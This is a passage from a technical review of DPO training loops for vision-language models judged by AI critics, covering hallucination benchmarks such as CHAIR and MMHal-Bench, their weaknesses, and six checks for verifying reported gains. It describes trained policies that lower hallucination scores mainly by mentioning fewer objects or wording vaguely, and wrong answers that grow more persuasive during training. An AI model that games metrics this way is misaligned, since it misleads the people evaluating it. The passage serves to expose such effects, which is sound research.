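Qiu and colleagues blame overfitting to easy pairs, in which the better answer is obvious. DA-DPO uses CLIP and a vision-language model to estimate how easy each pair is, then raises β for the easy ones so that they move the policy less. This recovered most of the drop on GQA and SEED-Bench but none on MME perception.

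More careful labels didn't remove the trade-off. When Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5 with plain DPO on human-labelled pairs, MME perception fell to 1,416 and CHAIRs rose to 58.3. With GPT-4V's labels, MME perception fell to 1,369. A loss of understanding therefore doesn't prove that the critic is biased, since preference training can cause that loss with several kinds of label. A random-pair control would help here too, by showing how much understanding the model loses from the same amount of training without useful labels.

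An appendix to *LLaVA-Critic* shows a milder version of the trade-off over three rounds and includes a run with GPT-4o as the critic.

| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MME perception | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90.7 | 54.0 | 3.19 | 57.5 | 1580.4 | 61.7 |
| Round 1 | 96.7 | 60.5 | 3.62 | 54.5 | 1561.8 | 62.1 |
| Round 2 | 97.0 | 65.2 | 3.67 | 54.6 | 1565.5 | 62.1 |
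| Round 3 | 100.3 | 67.3 | 3.91 | 54.4 | 1555.3 | 62.3 |
| Round 3, GPT-4o as critic | 100.6 | 67.1 | 3.79 | 54.8 | 1565.3 | 59.0 |

The three scores on the left rose in every round. MM-Vet, whose grader has a reference answer, fell three points in the first round and never recovered. With the 72B policy, MM-Vet rose from 63.7 to 67.1 and MME perception barely changed, so the loss isn't inevitable.

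The policy trained with GPT-4o as the critic was no better than the one trained with LLaVA-Critic, another sign that the critic's skill made little difference. Training on random pairs would show how much of the rise from 90.7 depends on having a critic.

### How shorter and vaguer captions lower CHAIR

Suppose a policy names ten objects in each caption. Each of the first six has a 2% chance of being invented, and each of the last four has a 10% chance, since invented objects tend to appear late in a caption. If the errors are independent, 41.9% of captions contain at least one invented object (CHAIRs), and 5.2% of all mentions are false (CHAIRi). If training makes the policy stop after six objects, CHAIRs falls to 11.4% and CHAIRi to 2%, although the policy recognizes objects no better than before. Each caption also names fewer real objects, 5.9 on average instead of 9.5.

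Vague wording has the same effect. If a policy has low confidence that an image shows a bench, it can write "some furniture", which can't count as an error because furniture isn't one of CHAIR's 80 object types.

In Qiu and colleagues' results for LLaVA-OneVision, DA-DPO reduced CHAIRs by about a third, from 41.3 to 28.0, but CHAIRi barely moved and coverage fell from 74.8% to 64.1%. The trained model made fewer mistakes per caption largely because it mentioned fewer things. There was also some real gain, because the share of false mentions on AMBER's own images fell from 8.4% to 7.0%. With LLaVA-v1.5, coverage rose while CHAIRs fell, so omission can't explain that improvement.

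Li and colleagues write that shorter captions don't lower CHAIRi by themselves, but that holds only if invented objects are spread evenly through a caption. Training on the critic's pairs shortened captions by 7%, so a small part of the fall in CHAIRi from 8.3 to 7.9 could come from length.

*Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends supplementing CHAIR with an F1 score, which combines the accuracy of object mentions with the share of real objects they cover. Reporting coverage and length separately is even more useful, because it shows where a change in F1 came from.

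Longer answers can also inflate a score. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) applied DPO to Janus-Pro, a model that both describes and generates images. The paper measured understanding by scoring answers from 0 to 6 on how many details from human captions they mentioned correctly. The score rose by 0.26, but answers also became about nine words longer. After controlling for length, 58% of the gain remained.

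### False statements in the preferred answers

A critic that only ranks answers can put false statements into the training data as examples to imitate. If all five captions of the small train contain a made-up detail, the highest-ranked one still becomes the preferred answer. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* that common ways of labelling a policy's own answers have this flaw and may reinforce the hallucinations they are meant to remove.

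Their alternative is a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer contains any hallucination. Its inputs are the image, the question, a reference answer and the answer being judged. The preferred answer is the one with the lowest probability, which must be below 50%, and the rejected answer is the one with the highest, which must be at least 50%. If all five answers fall on the same side of the 50% threshold, the loop discards the prompt.

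Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in two rounds. The first round used reference answers as the preferred ones, and the second used the policy's own answers. They ran the second round with and without the filter.

| Stage | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 48.7 | 14.6 | 2.53 | 50% |
| After round 2, filtered | 13.7 | 3.5 | 2.86 | 34% |
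| After round 2, unfiltered | 19.0 | 4.8 | 2.14 | 65% |

The filter improved every score, even though it removed nearly half of the training data. This supports the argument but doesn't quite prove it, because the filter also removed prompts for which all five answers were clean, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many preferred answers contained hallucinations without the filter. DPO also responds to differences between two answers, so a hallucination in both should have little effect, and those found only in the preferred answer should do the most harm.

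The complete method, which also gives more weight to pairs that are hard for the policy to separate, reduced CHAIRs from 55.0 to 12.3. AMBER coverage fell from 51.6% to 48.6%, while MMBench accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.5%. Reducing hallucination therefore doesn't have to reduce understanding, at least as measured by MMBench.

The classifier also has weaknesses. It learned from 8,400 answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that worked from a reference answer and a list of objects in the picture. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of new examples, but Yu and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. The training answers also came from the original policy, so the 90% agreement may not hold for answers written after round one.

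### How far hallucination benchmarks can be trusted

In the unfiltered run, two hallucination benchmarks moved in opposite directions between the first and second rounds. CHAIRs improved, falling from 48.7 to 19.0, while the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination rose from 50% to 65%. With only one of these results reported, the same model could have looked like a great success or a failure.

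CHAIR and MMHal-Bench measure different things. *Curing Semantic Drift* (2025) notes that CHAIR misses errors of position, relation and attribute. MMHal-Bench includes questions about these details, but its GPT grader also rewards informative answers, so the average score can hide a change in how often a model hallucinates. When Qiu and colleagues trained on GPT-4V's labels with plain DPO, the average stayed at 2.19 while the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 57% to 65%.

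MMHal-Bench is also small, with 96 image-question pairs according to *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026). If individual scores have a standard deviation of two points, the average has a standard error of 0.2. RLAIF-V's gain of 1.1 is well above that, but the gain of 0.13 that LLaVA-Critic produced on the same model is smaller than the standard error.

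Rao and Rachuri had to abandon a POPE-style test because Janus-Pro answered "no" to every question, both before and after training. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists the proportion of "yes" answers among the standard POPE figures. A proportion of zero would reveal this problem immediately.

Results can also differ between papers that use the same benchmark. For HA-DPO, an older method for reducing hallucination, Qiu and colleagues list AMBER coverage of 33.6% and hallucinations in 19.7% of responses, while Yu and colleagues list 52.1% and 35.6%. HA-DPO cut hallucination by making the model omit a third of the objects it used to mention according to the first pair of figures, but changed almost nothing according to the second. Published baselines are therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the starting model under the same conditions.

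The best evidence on agreement with people is about the graders, and it covers general answer quality more than hallucination. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o put roughly 91% of pairs of models in the same order as people did (a Kendall's τ of 0.82), compared with 73% of pairs of answers. For the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the figures were about 86% and 64%. When models differ widely, averaging over many answers hides many of a grader's mistakes. Two successive rounds of one policy are much more alike, so a grader that ranks models well could still put the rounds in the wrong order.

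Agreement with people was lower for scores than for choices. On answers about COCO photographs, the usual source of images for CHAIR, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.40. The correlation also depends on the setup. Over the whole collection, GPT-4V's scores correlated with human scores at 0.49 in the original study and 0.42 when Xiong and colleagues rebuilt the test.

*From Pixels to Prompts* recommends computing CHAIR for human captions as well as the model's, a check on rule-scored tests that needs no new human labels. People sometimes make mistakes, but a high score for their captions mostly reflects missing annotations and bad word matches. If human captions scored 5 on CHAIRi, a fall in a policy's score from 7 to 6 would be hard to interpret.

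### A procedure for checking a gain

These results suggest six checks for any loop that reports less hallucination or better understanding.

1. Run the whole loop again with random pairs, and once more with an untrained critic. Keep the prompts, the number of pairs, the DPO settings and the number of rounds the same, and let each policy write its own new answers. The critic's contribution is the difference between its policy and the random-pair policy, not the difference from the starting model. The untrained critic then shows what its training as a judge added. Random pairs are cheap because they need no judging, whereas Xiong and colleagues estimate that three rounds with GPT-4o as critic would cost about $690. A run with the critic's labels reversed would be a useful extra, since it should do worse than random pairs if the labels carry real information.

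2. Test the policies on rule-scored benchmarks that played no part in training the critic, unlike LLaVA-Critic's overlapping ones. Include at least one test of hallucination and two of understanding, because RLAIF-V and DA-DPO show that these can move in opposite directions. If a model has to grade some answers, use one from a different family. Rao and Rachuri graded generated images with a different version of CLIP from the one that had selected their training pairs, which is better than using the same version but may not remove a shared bias.

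3. Report length and coverage beside every hallucination score. For captions, that means CHAIRs, CHAIRi, the share of real objects mentioned and the average number of words. It also helps to cut the old and new captions to the same length and score them again. If the gain disappears, the new policy had mainly learned to stop sooner.

4. After every round, measure the critic's errors on the policy's current answers. A few hundred answers with trusted labels are enough to estimate how many wrong answers the critic accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. Keep the two rates separate, because a single agreement rate, such as self-reward fidelity, can rise when the critic merely becomes more lenient. Old answers won't do, since the wrong answers in the hidden-key experiment became more persuasive during training. Have the critic grade one fixed set as well, to show whether the critic itself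 has changed.

5. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds, and use enough test images. With 500 captions per policy and a CHAIRs of about 40, a difference has to reach roughly six points to be two standard errors from zero, if the two sets of captions are independent. Detecting the 2.2-point gap between the critic and random pairs would take about 4,000 captions per policy. Name the main test in advance. Rao and Rachuri's gain in understanding had a p-value of 0.005 over three seeds, which sounds convincing, but they had made 27 comparisons and it didn't survive the correction for that.

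6. Ask people to compare the final policy with both the starting model and the random-pair policy. Show them the image, shuffle the order and hide which model wrote which answer. Raters should mark false statements before they say which answer they prefer, because people can also favour a fluent, detailed answer over a correct one. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons.

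The random-pair run and the length and coverage figures should come first, because they need no human labels and can rule out the simplest explanations. Human comparison is the slowest of the six checks, but it is the only one that can catch errors that the critic, the rules and the grading models all miss.
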